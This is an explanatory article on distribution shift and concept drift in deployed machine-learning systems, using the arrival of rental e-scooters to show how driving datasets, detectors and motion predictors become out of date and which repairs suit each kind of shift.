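# Concept shift in deployed machine-learning systems: how e-scooters and other changes in traffic make training data out of date

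## Training data, representativeness and the arrival of e-scooters

A machine-learning system is a computer program that takes much of its behaviour from data. Its developers collect examples, fit the program to them and put it to use. If the world changes after the examples are collected, the system keeps giving answers that suited the earlier conditions. Researchers call any mismatch between past data and present cases a distribution shift, and they call it concept shift, or concept drift, when the correct answer for the same input has changed. The problem arises wherever people rely on such systems for long, including in credit scoring, hospital care and spam filtering. In city traffic, one example is the rental e-scooter, a stand-up electric vehicle with a handlebar and two small wheels, whose arrival is unusually well dated. It appeared on American streets in 2017, after researchers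 had collected several of the datasets they use to train and compare driving software.

### Learning from labelled examples

Developers mostly use supervised learning to build software that interprets street scenes. Each training example pairs an input with its correct answer, called the label. People supply some labels. For example, an annotator draws a box around every object in a camera image and picks a category for each from a fixed list. Other labels come from later observation. To train a program to predict where a cyclist will be in three seconds, developers only need to look up where the cyclist was three seconds later in the recording.

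Write x for an input, y for its label and f for the model, the fitted part of the program. Training adjusts the numbers inside f until the average error over the n stored examples is small:

(1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here L measures how far an output lies from the label. The average matters because it is a guide to the error on future cases, provided they follow the same probabilities as the old ones. The training distribution, P_train(x, y), gives the probability of input x and label y occurring together in the population that supplied the training data. The deployment distribution, P_t(x, y), gives the corresponding probability for the cases the system receives in use at time t. The standard theory of supervised learning assumes that the two distributions are equal.

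Developers usually test a model on examples that they kept out of training. This can reveal that a model has merely memorised its training examples, but not that the data are out of date, because the test examples are as old as the rest. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, warn that the word "generalization" can overstate what such tests show, since a model may pass and still have learned a pattern that does not hold where people will use it. They also quote the statistician David Hand, who thought the assumption that training data and future data have the same distribution was "perhaps more often incorrect than correct".

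### From detector to planner

A self-driving car commonly deals with other road users in three stages. The detector finds objects in the data from cameras, laser scanners and radar, and assigns each a category such as car, cyclist or pedestrian. The motion predictor uses these objects and their recent tracks to forecast where each will be over the next few seconds. The planner then computes a path and speed that keep the car clear of the forecast positions. Some newer designs train a single network for the whole task, without clearly separate stages, but they depend on past data just as much.

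A mistake in classifying a road user can carry through to the path that an autonomous vehicle plans. Sanders and Karpinski (2021), in *Implications for Interactions Between Micromobility and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe how this could happen with an e-scooter. The rider stands upright and may be on the pavement, so a system could mistake the rider for a pedestrian and predict the scooter's motion using patterns learned from people on foot. Over 2.5 seconds, one of the horizons that Sanders and Karpinski mention for such predictions, someone walking at 3 miles per hour covers about 11 feet (3.4 metres), while a scooter at 10 miles per hour covers about 37 feet (11 metres). A path planned around a pedestrian may therefore not leave enough room for the rider.

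Many predictors also use an object's measured speed, which should correct much of the error for a rider moving steadily. It helps less with a rider standing at the kerb, about to set off. Sanders and Karpinski argue from geometry and report no vehicle test, so they can say how large the error could be but not how often it occurs.

### Representative data

Developers tend to ask whether old data are "representative" when they want to know if the data will work for new cases. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, reviewed how scientists use the word and found no generally accepted definition. Two of the meanings they describe conflict in practice. One is a miniature of the population, which keeps the same proportions, so if scooter riders make up 2% of road users, they also make up 2% of the examples. The other is coverage, which requires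 examples of every relevant group, whatever its size. To achieve coverage, developers may have to collect far more examples of riders than they would get from an ordinary drive.

A test dataset of 1,000 road users that matches the mix on the street contains about 20 scooter riders. Suppose a model's forecasts are wrong for a quarter of riders. With 20 independent cases, the standard error of the estimated error rate is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 20), or nearly 10 percentage points, so the estimate could plausibly come out at 10% or at 40%. With 500 riders, the standard error drops to about 2 points, but the dataset no longer shows how common riders are on the street.

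Which of the two a team needs depends on what it wants to find out. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard define representativeness relative to the target of the analysis, and *Predictive Representativity* (2025), a study of skin-cancer detection, lists fitness for a purpose among the established senses of the term. The study also warns that a perfect fit to one population does not show how well a model will perform in another, which is equally true of streets.

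The population therefore needs to be defined too. For machine learning, *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) defines it as all possible observations in the field of application, and concludes that nobody can demonstrate that a sample is representative without knowing how the population is distributed. The distribution of city traffic is surely unknown, so a claim that a driving dataset is representative has to rest on argument about where, when and how its makers recorded it.

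Disputes over what period data can represent are much older than computers. Chasalow and Levy describe one in the American life-insurance business of the 1880s. Insurers charged Black applicants the standard rate for two-thirds of the standard benefit, citing the 1870 census and other mortality data, and maintained that the difference in death rates would last forever. Their opponents replied that the Civil War had marked a break between past and present, and that Black applicants had a right to equal treatment regardless of the death rates. The statistical dispute was less about whether the data had been accurate when collected than about whether they could represent people living later.

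Training data are representative when their mix of cases and the relationship between inputs and correct answers match those in deployment closely enough for a stated purpose. A dataset can stay the same while the city it describes changes, so data that were good enough for forecasting road users' behavior in 2016 may no longer be good enough in 2019. Adding more recordings from 2016 would not fix this.

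### E-scooters on the street

Smith, in *Micromobility Vehicles in the Park*, traces small vehicles at the margins of the road back to the roller skates and velocipedes of the nineteenth century, and lists kick scooters, skateboards and Segways among the e-scooter's relatives. Recordings from before 2017 may well contain a few of these vehicles, but rental companies later made e-scooters more common.

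Shared e-scooters arrived in Santa Monica, California, a year before the city published *Shared Mobility Pilot Program Set to Launch* (September 2018). The U.S. Department of Energy's *Shared Micromobility Ridership was Evenly Split between Scooters and Bikes in 2023* (2024) also dates the first scooter systems to 2017, but its trip data begin in 2018. The National Association of City Transportation Officials (NACTO) counted 38.5 million scooter trips in the United States that year. By the end of December, companies offered more than 85,000 scooters in about 100 cities, according to NACTO's *Shared Micromobility in the U.S.* The count rose to 86 million trips in 2019, according to NACTO's *2019 Shared Micromobility Snapshot* (2020). These totals are approximate because cities that made spot checks found discrepancies with the companies' reports.

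Scooter use grew unevenly, both across cities and over time. The Los Angeles, San Diego and Austin regions accounted for 40% of scooter trips in 2018, so a car in another city could have encountered very few scooters. In mid-March 2020, as the pandemic took hold, the rental company Lime reported that its global revenue had fallen by 69% in three days.

NACTO counted 58 million e-scooter trips in 2025, up from 45 million in 2024, but only in the systems it surveyed in its member cities. It cautions against comparing these figures with its earlier totals, so the apparent fall from 86 million is not evidence of decline. NABSA, an industry association, has a wider count for North America. InTransition's *Shared Micromobility Trips Hit Record High* (2025) gives NABSA's figure for 2024 as 85 million e-scooter trips. For 2025, NABSA (2026) reports 237 million trips on shared bikes and scooters together,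 5% more than the year before.

A regulation allowed e-scooters on Germany's public roads from 15 June 2019, with a top speed of 20 km/h and a ban on pavement riding, according to *E-Scooter* (2019) by the parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. Four companies were renting them out in Berlin that month. Trip counts like the American ones leave out privately owned scooters, but accident records give a rough picture of the wider trend. Experten, an insurance trade publication that cites official statistics, reports 16,496 e-scooter accidents with injuries in Germany in 2025, up from 8,341 in 2022. *E-Scooter-Unfälle* (Pappelbaum, 2026) reports that their share of all injury accidents rose from 4.1% to 5.5% within a year. More riding, riskier riding or fuller reporting could each explain such a rise.

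E-scooters are changing too. A draft regulation of October 2025, the Bundesrat's *Verordnung zur Änderung der Elektrokleinstfahrzeuge-Verordnung und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2025), required turn indicators on new scooters, brought the riding rules closer to those for bicycles and let scooters already in use keep their old design. The Bundesrat, Germany's upper house, approved it with changes that December. Scooters with and without indicators will presumably share German streets for years.

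Paris banned rental e-scooters in 2023. It had been one of the first big cities to adopt them, in 2018, and by 2022 people were making about 20 million trips a year there on 15,000 rental scooters, according to DW's *Paris bids rental e-scooters 'adieu'* (2023). On 2 April 2023 the city asked its voters whether to keep them. Ville de Paris' *Proclamation des résultats* (2023) records that 103,084 of the 1,382,322 registered voters took part, and that 89.03% of valid votes were against keeping them. The ban took effect on 1 September and applied only to rentals. Most of the rental scooters were moved to other cities, including Lille, London, Copenhagen and Berlin.

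Several well-known datasets predate rental e-scooters. ImageNet, a collection of web photographs used to train many image-recognition models, dates from 2009, and its most widely used subset from 2012. A team from Karlsruhe and Chicago recorded the driving dataset KITTI around Karlsruhe in September and October 2011. Microsoft and academic partners released COCO, a set of everyday photographs with labelled objects, in 2014. Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from 50 cities, most of them German, followed in 2016, three years before e-scooters became legal on German roads. The company nuTonomy recorded the driving dataset nuScenes in Boston and Singapore in 2018, the first full year of e-scooter rentals in the United States.

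These dates matter most for research models, because companies that run driverless taxis collect recordings from their own fleets and can update them. The age of the training data alone does not prove that a model fails on scooters, so its performance on them has to be measured.

### A small group inside a large average

Someone who measures only a system's overall error can easily miss a failure on a new group, and simple arithmetic explains why. Take N encounters with road users, of which a share s involves the new group. The old population then accounts for (1 − s)N encounters and the new group for sN. If the error rates are e_old and e_new, the number of errors is (1 − s)N × e_old + sN × e_new. Dividing by N gives the overall error:

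E = (1 − s) × e_old + s × e_new

As an illustration, suppose motion forecasts are wrong for 25% of scooter riders and 5% of other road users, and riders make up 2% of encounters. Out of 10,000 encounters, the 200 with riders produce 50 errors and the other 9,800 produce 490, so the overall error rate is 5.4%, compared with 5% without scooters. The overall rate rises by only 0.4 percentage points, even though forecasts are wrong five times as often for riders, who account for about 9% of all errors.

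Rearranged, the formula gives the rise in error directly: E − e_old = s × (e_new − e_old). When s is small, even a very large gap between the two error rates raises the overall error only slightly. If every forecast for a rider were wrong, the overall error in this example would still be only 6.9%. With the original error rates, the result depends on the riders' share as follows.

| Riders' share of encounters | Overall error | Riders' share of all errors |
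|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| 2% | 5.4% | 9.3% |
| 10% | 7.0% | 35.7% |
| 20% | 9.0% | 55.6% |

A test set from before 2017 corresponds to the top row, near enough. However often developers rerun it, the result stays at 5%.

The calculation assumes that e_old stays fixed, which may be too optimistic. If cyclists swerve around parked scooters, or pedestrians step off the pavement to avoid them, forecasts for the old population can get worse too. The calculation also gives every encounter the same weight, although a wrong forecast for a rider directly in front of the car matters far more than one for a pedestrian across the road. Finally, s has to be a share of encounters, for which trip totals and accident shares are only proxies. It also varies with place and time. In the American data for 2018, scooter use was highest at weekends and rose from late morning into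 the afternoon.

A team that knows e_old and e_new separately can calculate the overall error for any street from the local s. When the ban removed rental scooters from Paris, s fell, and the overall error of a forecasting model with the error rates above would have fallen too. Its forecasts for the remaining, privately owned scooters would still have been as poor as before. In Berlin, where some of the Paris fleet went, the same model's overall error would have risen.

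## Covariate shift, label shift, concept shift and new classes

The Paris ban changed how often riders would appear in a forecasting model's input, but not the correct forecast for each rider. Other changes do alter the correct forecast. Developers have to address these two kinds of change in different ways, and they can use probability theory to distinguish them fairly precisely.

### Two ways to split the joint distribution

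The joint distribution P(x, y), of which the training and deployment distributions are two cases, is equal to either of two products:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x) = P(y) × P(x|y)

P(x) is the frequency of input x, whatever its label. P(y|x), read as "the probability of y given x", is the share of cases with input x whose correct label is y. In the second product, P(y) is the overall frequency of label y, and P(x|y) is the share of cases with label y that have input x.

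Suppose a camera records only pedestrians and cyclists. Cyclists make up 10% of the recordings, and 40% of cyclists appear as small, blurred shapes, so blurred cyclists make up 4% of the recordings. If blurred shapes make up 16% of the recordings, a quarter of those shapes are cyclists, and 16% × 25% is again 4%.

Covariate shift means that P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same (a covariate is an input variable). Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then used at night. Dark images become far more common, but the correct label for a cyclist under a street lamp is still "cyclist".

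Label shift means that P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same. For example, a new cycle lane in front of the camera might raise the share of cyclists from 10% to 20% without changing what cyclists look like.

Concept shift is a change in P(y|x). *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues, 2025) describes it in software that controls traffic lights. The software receives the number of vehicles waiting in each lane. When traffic patterns change, the same queues can lead to very different traffic over the next few minutes, so the best choice of green light may change too.

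A new class changes the set of categories that the task requires. It belongs to Y_t, the set required at time t, but not to Y_train, the set in the training labels. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes a network trained on Cityscapes that encounters a dog crossing the road. Cityscapes has no category for dogs, so every answer the network can give is wrong.

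These definitions overlap in one place, because label shift can also change P(y|x). After the cycle lane opens, blurred cyclists make up 8% of recordings and blurred pedestrians about 10.7%, so a blurred shape is now a cyclist in 43% of cases instead of 25%, although only the label frequencies have changed. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) lists a change in P(y|x) among the effects of label shift. The overlap disappears when each input has only one possible correct label, because the frequency of cyclists then doesn't affect the correct label for a given image.

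*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) separates label shift from concept shift by whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label. In medical diagnosis, the disease (y) causes the symptoms (x), so the natural split is P(y) × P(x|y), and label shift is a change in P(y) alone. In card-fraud detection, the paper takes the customer's behaviour (x) to determine the label (y), so the natural split is P(x) × P(y|x), and concept shift is a change in P(y|x). In traffic, recognition resembles diagnosis because a cyclist's presence causes the camera image, while forecasting resembles fraud detection because a road user's present state leads to the later position.

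### The dispute over terms

Moreno-Torres and colleagues wrote their 2012 review because researchers were using these terms inconsistently. They trace "covariate shift" to a paper from about a decade earlier, and "dataset shift", their term for any difference between the training and test joint distributions, to a book edited by Quiñonero-Candela and others. They call label shift "prior probability shift", and they proposed "concept shift" to replace the older "concept drift". One definition they collected, by Cieslak and Chawla, used "covariate shift" for a change in P(y|x) caused by a hidden variable. Most other researchers would call that concept shift, as does the 2012 review, which Chawla co-authored.

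The review defines concept shift more narrowly than many later papers do. For problems in which x causes y, its definition requires P(x) to stay constant while P(y|x) changes. The review puts cases in which both change into a leftover group, which it calls rare and so hard that "we currently consider them impossible to solve". The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the broader definition, under which any change in P(y|x) counts. Definitions of label shift also vary. The usual one holds P(x|y) constant, but Taschin and colleagues hold P(y|x) constant.

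Researchers disagree most about how to categorize new classes. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) treat their appearance as concept shift, which they also call semantic shift. Their example is a dog-and-cat classifier that is shown a fox. Yet their formal definition mentions only a change in P(y|x), which could happen without any new class. Hodge and colleagues use a new class to illustrate label shift, and use "concept shift" only for a change in P(y|x) while P(x) stays constant.

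Other works use these terms differently. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses "semantic shift" for new classes and distinguishes it from covariate and label shift, whereas *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) defines semantic shift as a change in P(y). *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives new classes as an example of covariate shift. Ferreira and colleagues call a new class a "novelty threat" and use "semantic shift" for familiar categories with unfamiliar attributes, such as pedestrians in winter coats for a detector trained on summer images.

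A developer who looked up the arrival of e-scooters in this literature could therefore find it under concept shift, label shift, covariate shift or a heading of its own. Each usage is partly justified. If we add the new category to the old list of labels with a past probability of zero, its frequency then rises from zero, which resembles label shift. Images of the new category are unfamiliar, which resembles covariate shift, and some old images may now need the new label, which is concept shift. The best reason for a separate name is practical, since reweighting the old examples cannot make a model predict a category that is missing from its list of labels.

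### Which kind of shift an e-scooter causes

The answer depends on which part of the driving system receives the scooter, and on what its developers want from that part.

For object detection, the e-scooter mainly introduces a new appearance, a rider who glides along without taking steps. If annotators are instructed to label anyone on a scooter as a person, this is covariate shift, because the images are unfamiliar but a correct category already exists. How many of these riders detectors miss has to be measured.

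In a classification task, the same scooter becomes a new class when the developers decide that "person" is too coarse because the car should treat riders and walkers differently. *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar decision about motor traffic, in which the category "vehicle" is split into passenger, commercial and emergency vehicles because they require different actions.

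Splitting a category also changes the correct labels for some old data. Recordings from before 2017 may contain a few kick scooters, whose riders an annotator would have labelled as pedestrians. Under the new list of classes, the correct label for those same riders is "scooter rider", so adding the class also causes a little concept shift.

Once a system has a category for scooter riders, further growth in scooter traffic is mostly label shift. American scooter trips more than doubled between 2018 and 2019, and a detector that already recognised riders well would have had to recognise them more often, but not to learn anything new about their appearance.

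In a simplified example, the motion predictor receives only the category "upright person" and has to forecast how far that person will travel in 3 seconds. In the old data, everyone walks at 1.4 m/s and covers 4.2 metres. Then 10% of upright persons start riding scooters at 5 m/s and cover 15 metres. This is concept shift, because the input is the same as before but the correct answer is different in a tenth of cases.

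(With only one possible input, P(y|x) is the same thing as P(y), so the change also fits the letter of the definition of label shift. By the causal rule of Moreno-Torres and colleagues it is concept shift, since forecasting runs from the present state to the later position.)

Retraining on new recordings does not solve the problem, because a model that minimises the average squared error will predict the mean speed, and nobody in the example moves at that speed. The mean is 0.9 × 1.4 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.76 m/s, or 5.28 metres in 3 seconds.

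| Predictor | Forecast distance in 3 s | Error for walkers | Error for riders | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4.2 m | none | 10.8 m too short | 1.08 m |
| Retrained, no rider feature | 5.28 m | 1.08 m too long | 9.72 m too short | 1.94 m |
| Retrained, with rider feature | 4.2 m or 15 m | none | none | 0 m |

Retraining without a rider feature reduces the average squared error by only a tenth, from 11.7 to 10.5 square metres, and nearly doubles the average absolute error. It makes the forecasts wrong for walkers, nine-tenths of the people concerned, for whom they were previously right. The error for riders, almost eleven metres before retraining, falls by about a metre.

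A predictor that outputs several possible paths with probabilities would do better. After retraining, it could assign 90% to the short path and 10% to the long one, which is correct for the group as a whole. The planner could then leave room for the long path, but it would have to do so for every pedestrian, because the predictor cannot distinguish those who are riding from those who are not.

The mean also depends on where and when the developers collect the new data. If q is the share of upright persons who are riding, the mean speed is 1.4 + 3.6q m/s, which is 1.47 m/s on a street where 2% ride and 2.12 m/s where 20% do. A model fitted to a city's average is therefore wrong where the share differs from that average, such as by the river on a sunny Saturday. If the model has the rider feature, its forecasts stay right for any q.

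### A hidden variable turns one kind into another

Let u stand for whether a person is walking or riding. The predictor's correct answer then depends on two things:

P_t(y|x) = P_t(walking|x) × P(y|x, walking) + P_t(riding|x) × P(y|x, riding)

The arrival of scooters raised the probability of riding, while walkers and riders kept their usual speeds, so only the weights in this sum changed. A predictor that does not receive u faces concept shift, because the left-hand side, P(y|x), has changed. For a predictor that also receives u, the same change in traffic is covariate shift, because P(y|x, u) is constant and only the frequency of the combination "upright person, riding" has changed.

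Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) make this argument in general form in *When Shift Happens*. If a hidden variable influences both the input and the answer, a change in its distribution can produce covariate, label and concept shift all at once. The relationship between input and answer stays stable for each value of the hidden variable, but developers cannot use that stability while the variable is missing from their data. *Learning When the Concept Shifts* (2024) reaches a similar result with a causal model. A new environment changes only the inputs unless there is a hidden influence, in which case the best linear model differs between environments.

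Reddy and colleagues also simulated a case in which y rises with x within every environment, but the average of a hidden variable differs between environments. A regression on x alone, fitted to all the environments together, wrongly predicted that y falls as x rises. Adding summary statistics of each environment, such as the mean of x, corrected the direction. Adding a further input that carried information about the hidden variable improved predictions on new environments, and a model given the variable itself did best.

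In traffic, such stand-ins include measured speed while the rider is moving, the absence of a walking motion, and a position in the cycle lane. A real predictor that receives them is much less exposed than the one in the example.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, examined naturally occurring shifts in five tabular datasets, with 86,000 model configurations, and found that changes in P(y|x) were the most common kind. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes this to missing variables and hidden confounders (variables that influence both input and answer). It says that changes in P(x) are more common in image data, because people label different images consistently. Neither paper is about driving, but a detector receives images, while a predictor often receives something closer to a table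 row, with a category, a position and a speed. Concept shift is therefore probably the greater worry for the predictor.

### The objection that the scooter is visible

Someone may object that the predictor in the example is a straw man, and that e-scooters never caused concept shift at all. The argument has four steps:

1. Concept shift requires that the correct answer, or its probability, change for the same input.
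2. The input to a driving system is the sensor data, and the scooter is visible there.
3. An image of a scooter rider is therefore a different input from any image of a pedestrian, and no image has acquired a new correct answer.
4. Only the frequency of images has changed, so the shift is covariate.

The first step is the definition. The second is true of the whole system but not of many of its parts. A predictor that receives a category and a position from the detector has no access to the pixels, so its input is the same. The objection is stronger for newer designs that train one network to go from sensor data to steering, but the scooter still has to be visible. At 80 metres the deck may cover a few pixels, and a parked car can hide it completely. The head and shoulders that remain visible could belong to a walker or a rider, and the probability of each changed when scooters arrived.

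A less obvious weakness of the third step is that it assumes the old distribution contained a correct answer for images of scooter riders, and that this answer stayed the same. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that P(y|x) has no definite value for inputs that had zero probability in the old distribution, since any value would be consistent with it. If the old population had no scooter riders, there is no fact about whether P(y|x) changed for their images, and neither "covariate shift" nor "concept shift" applies under the usual definitions.

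Chen and Xia propose a measure that avoids the gap. It pairs new inputs with old ones so that the distance between partners is small, then averages the difference between the partners' labels. An extra term, omitted here, makes the pairing unique. In the example of walking and riding speeds, nine-tenths of the new cases are walkers, who pair with old walkers at the same speed. The remaining tenth are riders. Since the old data contain only walkers, each rider pairs with a walker who is 3.6 m/s slower. The concept shift is therefore 0.1 × 3.6 = 0.36 m/s.

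The measure also gives 0.36 m/s for the predictor that receives only "upright person". In that case the inputs do not change at all, whereas with pixels there is also some covariate shift. So the images did change, as the objector says, but on this measure something else changed too.

The measure treats a different input with its own label as if it were an old input whose label had changed. Although one could object to this, the labels of the nearest old cases are a reasonable guide to the mistakes a model will make, because models tend to handle unfamiliar inputs according to their resemblance to familiar ones. Chen and Xia also prove an upper limit on the error in deployment that combines the error on the old data with terms for both kinds of shift. The result depends on how one measures the distance between two images, and there is no single correct way to do so.

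The objection is partly right, because the statement "e-scooters caused concept shift" is incomplete until someone specifies the component and the features it receives.

### When the input really is identical

A change in traffic rules can cause concept shift by changing the correct label for the same image. Germany allowed e-scooters on public roads from 15 June 2019. If an enforcement camera's software labelled every vehicle as permitted on the road or not, the correct label for a scooter photographed on 14 June would be "not permitted". For an identical photograph taken the next day, it would be "permitted", provided the scooter met the new requirements. Better cameras would not help, because nothing in the pixels distinguishes the two cases.

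This is concept shift under both the broad and the narrow definition. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter, similarly describes concept shift as a change in the definitions of labels, with examples such as diagnostic criteria for mental illness and regional American names for soft drinks. Lamaakal and colleagues built a set of tests that keep the images fixed and change the rule that assigns their labels. They also prove that unlabelled images alone cannot reveal such a change, which matters for anyone monitoring a deployed system.

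Adding the date to the input turns even this case into covariate shift. The correct answer for a photograph together with its date never changes, and the system only receives later dates than before. This is formally valid, but it does not help the developers, because every old example has an early date and none contains information about the new rule.

A bus lane that cars may use after 7 p.m. is a contrasting example. If a model learned mostly from daytime recordings and does not receive the time as an input, moving the service to the evening causes concept shift, because the same image of a car in the bus lane now usually shows a legal manoeuvre. Adding the clock time turns this into covariate shift too, but here the approach works if the old data include enough labelled evening scenes. An added feature can make old labels useful again if the old data cover the new values of that feature,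 which they cannot do for the German rule.

### Which repair fits which shift

For covariate shift, developers can often keep their old labels and change how much each example counts. The weight of an example is the ratio of its input's new frequency to its old one:

w(x) = P_t(x) / P_train(x)

P(y|x) is the same in both distributions, so the weighted average of the errors on old examples estimates the average error in deployment, and developers can train the model to minimise that weighted average. The textbook chapter explains how to obtain the weights without new labels. Developers mix old inputs with an equal number of new ones and train a second classifier to tell them apart. If an input is three times as likely to be new as old according to this classifier, its weight is 3.

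Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 old images show night scenes, and half of the cases in deployment do. Each night image then gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, and each daytime image a weight of 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56. This weighting makes the estimate less precise, because it now depends heavily on the 1,000 night images. By a standard formula, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, the weighted set is equivalent to about 3,600 equally weighted images.

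Reweighting is much less reliable for scooters. If the 10,000 old images include five kick scooters, and scooters now appear in 2% of cases, each of the five gets a weight of 40. The model would learn what a scooter rider looks like from only five people. If the old data contain no scooters, the formula divides by zero and there are no examples to reweight.

The textbook chapter describes a medical case of the same kind. A start-up developing a blood test for a disease of older men had taken its healthy samples from university students. The students differed from the patients in age, diet, hormone levels and much else. The company consulted the chapter's authors, who thought the usual corrections would probably fail.

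Label shift allows a similar repair with weights P_t(y) / P_train(y), which University of Pennsylvania's *Distribution shift*, a set of lecture notes, derives from the second way of splitting the joint distribution. The new label frequencies are unknown at first, but developers can work them out from the model's own outputs and its known error rates. Say a model recognises 90% of cyclists and mistakes 5% of pedestrians for cyclists. On the street it now answers "cyclist" in 22% of cases. If p is the true share of cyclists, then

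0.90p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.22

and p is 0.20. If cyclists were 10% of the training data, each old cyclist should now count double. The method requires that P(x|y) has stayed the same and that the street contains only categories the model already knows. Scooter riders break the second condition. Those whom the model takes for cyclists inflate its estimate of the number of cyclists, and the calculation gives no sign that anything is wrong.

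Adapting to concept shift requires new labels, because the old ones are no longer correct. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* calls it the hardest kind of shift for any learning method, on the grounds that no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relationship between inputs and labels. The textbook chapter recommends collecting new labels and retraining from scratch if the task has changed completely. If the task is changing slowly, a few more training steps on recent data may be enough.

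Lamaakal and colleagues measured how much new labels help when the images stay the same. Their tests use everyday objects and species of animals and plants, so the numbers do not carry over to traffic, but the comparison is still useful. The old model was right in 51.6% of the cases that the revised rule affected. Giving it new written descriptions of the categories raised this to 65.8%. Retraining the whole model on 16 newly labelled images for each changed concept raised it to 90.1%, but lowered accuracy on the unaffected cases from 94.2% to 74.2%. The team's own method, which concentrates the changes on affected images, reached more than 92% on both affected and unaffected cases.

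New labels are not always enough. In the speed example, training on them led to the forecast of 1.76 m/s. When a hidden variable causes the concept shift, developers also need to give the model that variable or a good stand-in for it. Looking for one before paying for labels is worthwhile, because a model without it will need new labels again whenever the share of riders changes.

To handle a new class, a classifier needs a new category. A classifier with ten categories usually outputs ten probabilities that add up to 1. If none of the categories is for scooter riders, it divides all the probability for a scooter rider among ten wrong answers. Reweighting or adding more labels from the old list only changes how the probability is divided. Ferreira and colleagues therefore advise that a system that detects a novel object should not rely on the same model for a better estimate, and should respond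 in some other way.

To add the category, developers have to change the model's list of outputs, collect examples of riders and ask annotators to recheck old images in which kick-scooter riders were labelled as pedestrians. The motion predictor then has to take the new category as an input and learn the speeds that go with it. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the system's purpose. An emergency brake that stops for anything in the car's path can work without the category, but a planner needs it to predict whether the person at the kerb will be 4 or 15 metres away in 3 seconds.

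## What e-scooters did to detection and motion prediction

Researchers have tested detectors on e-scooter riders since at least 2021. For motion prediction, they have mostly measured how riders move. Those measurements indicate what a predictor should model, but not how often older predictors are wrong about riders.

### A detector older than the e-scooter

*Detection of E-scooter Riders in Naturalistic Scenes* (Apurv, Tian and Sherony, 2021) describes one of the first tests, in which a car with six cameras recorded 83 encounters with scooter riders in Indianapolis. The team started with YOLOv3, a widely used detector trained on COCO, whose 80 categories include "person" but not "e-scooter". YOLOv3 labels scooter riders as persons, so the team added a second network, MobileNetV2, to tell riders from pedestrians.

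The combined system first uses YOLOv3 to draw a box around each person. It then makes the box three times as wide and extends it downwards by a quarter of its height, to include any scooter under the person's feet. MobileNetV2 takes the enlarged crop and outputs a number between 0 (not riding) and 1 (riding). The team started with a version of MobileNetV2 that had learned general visual features from ImageNet, and trained it further on 18,948 crops, half of them showing riders. Training only a new final layer gave 87% accuracy on crops from a separate day of recording. Training the upper layers as well raised this to 91%.

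To test the whole system, the team drew 276 images at random from 12 encounters on that separate day and counted 171 riders and 985 pedestrians in them by hand. The system recognised 127 of the riders, or 74%. Of the other 44, YOLOv3 failed to detect 31 as persons, and MobileNetV2 misclassified 13 as pedestrians.

The same figures imply that YOLOv3 alone found 140 of the 171 riders (82%) and 622 of the 985 pedestrians (63%). A person on a scooter therefore still looked enough like a person for YOLOv3 to detect most riders, though it labelled all 140 as "person" because it had no category for riders. The second network cut the number of riders with the wrong label from 140 to 13, but it could not recover the 31 riders (18%) whom YOLOv3 had missed.

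These figures do not establish that YOLOv3 detects riders better than pedestrians. The team selected encounters in which a rider interacted with the car, whereas many pedestrians in the same images were probably far away or partly hidden behind one another. Apurv and colleagues report that many of the missed riders were far from the car, so distance clearly mattered. A fair comparison would match riders and pedestrians by their size in the image. The 171 riders also come from only 12 encounters. Treating the riders as independent cases gives the 82% a standard error of 3 percentage points, but counting each encounter as a single case raises it to 11 points, in which case the 19-point gap between riders and pedestrians could be due to chance.

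The team used YOLOv3 to cut the training crops out of the recordings, so the crops include only riders whom the old detector had already found. The second network was therefore not trained on the hardest cases, the riders YOLOv3 missed, and any new detector trained on these crops alone will have the same gap in its training data.

The label "rider" would also be less reliable on an ordinary street than it was in the test. The system labelled 133 people as riders, and 127 of them (95%) were. But riders made up 18% of the people YOLOv3 found in the test images. On a street where they make up 2%, the same error rates would produce about 18 correct and 9 false "rider" labels for every 1,000 people found, so a third of the labels would be wrong. Developers can reduce this effect of label shift by raising the score that MobileNetV2 must reach before the system labels someone a rider, but the system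 would then miss more riders.

### Detection with thousands of labelled riders

For several years, researchers who wanted to train a detector on scooters had little public data. Chen, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Evaluation of Real-Time Object Detection for Electric Scooters*, collected 2,013 images in Charlottesville, Virginia, using a scooter and a pair of camera glasses, and trained 22 versions of YOLO on them. The test images contained 1,468 cars but only five scooters, so finding one more scooter would have raised the share found by 20 percentage points. "Scooter" came last in both of the versions for which they give results by category, but this means very little with so few examples. Datasets that keep the proportions of street traffic tend to contain too few scooters for a reliable test.

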